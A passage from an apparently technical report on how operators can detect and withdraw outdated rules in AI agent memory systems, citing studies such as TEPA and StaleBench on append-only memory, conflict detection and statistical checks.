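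An uncorrected memory can be worse than none. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated an agent that learns which tool works for each kind of task. At one point the right tool changes without notice. After the change, an agent with an *append-only* memory, which keeps every old lesson active, succeeded on 21% of tasks, while an agent with no memory succeeded on 31%. An agent using TEPA, which stops retrieving a lesson once new results contradict it, succeeded on 95%. The results were nearly the same when the tools worked on real files.

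Overwriting each lesson with the latest success did no better than append-only memory in this test. An agent that keeps using the old tool may never have the success that would trigger the update. But on a separate benchmark where the new fact is stated directly, overwriting matched TEPA at 89%, while append-only memory scored 58%. An operator who already knows the right answer can therefore overwrite the rule in one step. If the only evidence is that agents keep failing, the old rule should be removed first.

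The tool tests used scripted programs instead of a language model, so the 21% figure applies to an agent that always follows outdated lessons. A language model might sometimes ignore them.

### Confirming that behaviour has changed

Agents can ignore a replacement rule as they can any other. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents received the latest value of a changed fact in 55 test episodes and acted on it in only 30.

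A small test can detect whether agents still often follow a withdrawn rule. If agents complete 59 matching tasks in a row without the old behaviour, the operator can be about 95% confident that it now occurs in fewer than 5% of such tasks. The hypothetical fleet does 59 matching tasks in about six hours. The test should include every model in the fleet and tasks worded differently from the original case.

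The operator should repeat it after upgrading the memory software. *StaleBench* found that a later release of Mem0 had lost the step for judging between old and new facts, although its documented interface had not changed.

### Signs that a rule has gone bad

All of this starts only when someone suspects the rule. One sign is a cluster of failures among the tasks that retrieved it. TEPA tests this idea by counting *s* successes and *f* failures for each lesson and estimating its success rate as

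> (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

TEPA withdraws a lesson if its estimated success rate falls below 0.3 after at least five results. On its own, this test would be slow to remove an established lesson, since one with 20 successes would need 49 failures. TEPA therefore also withdraws a lesson if its success rate over recent tasks falls below 0.34. This worked well in the simulations, where the software always knew whether a task had failed, but it would miss hidden errors like those from the pagination rule.

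Repeated overrides by other overseers are a promising sign that a correction is wrong, because people can see errors that an automatic check would miss. Cursor's Bugbot can disable rules that attract objections, and LiSA lowers a rule's confidence when reports contradict it. No published test measures how quickly either would catch an established rule that has become wrong. The closest evidence is a simulation by Zhou and colleagues in which new feedback contradicted a user's stored preferences. After the preferences reversed, append-only memory succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for no memory and 87% for a version of TEPA that also tries out new entries. The feedback in that simulation did not come from several overseers who might disagree.

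An operator could suspend a rule for review after two people independently override it. Rules that add a safety check should stay in force during the review, or two impatient users could switch one off.

Shen and colleagues tested a third sign, conflict with a newer rule. Their software checks the entries a search returns for pairs on the same subject with opposite wording or different numbers, and withholds the older entry. It needs no revocation mark, and it eliminated unsafe actions with Mem0 when the policies arrived as ordinary text. With Zep it only reduced them from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. Across all the systems, it also withheld 22 of 132 current entries. An early version guessed which entry was older from the order of the search results. On one system it kept the revoked policy and hid the current one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps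 both entries when it cannot tell their ages, and reports the conflict. An operator would be wise to have a person review both rules and make the decision.

Some rules become outdated without producing any of these signs at first. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that memory systems update in response to incoming messages, so if someone changes a database directly and no message mentions it, the old note stays in use and still looks relevant. Checking a rule on its expiry date can catch this even if nobody has complained.
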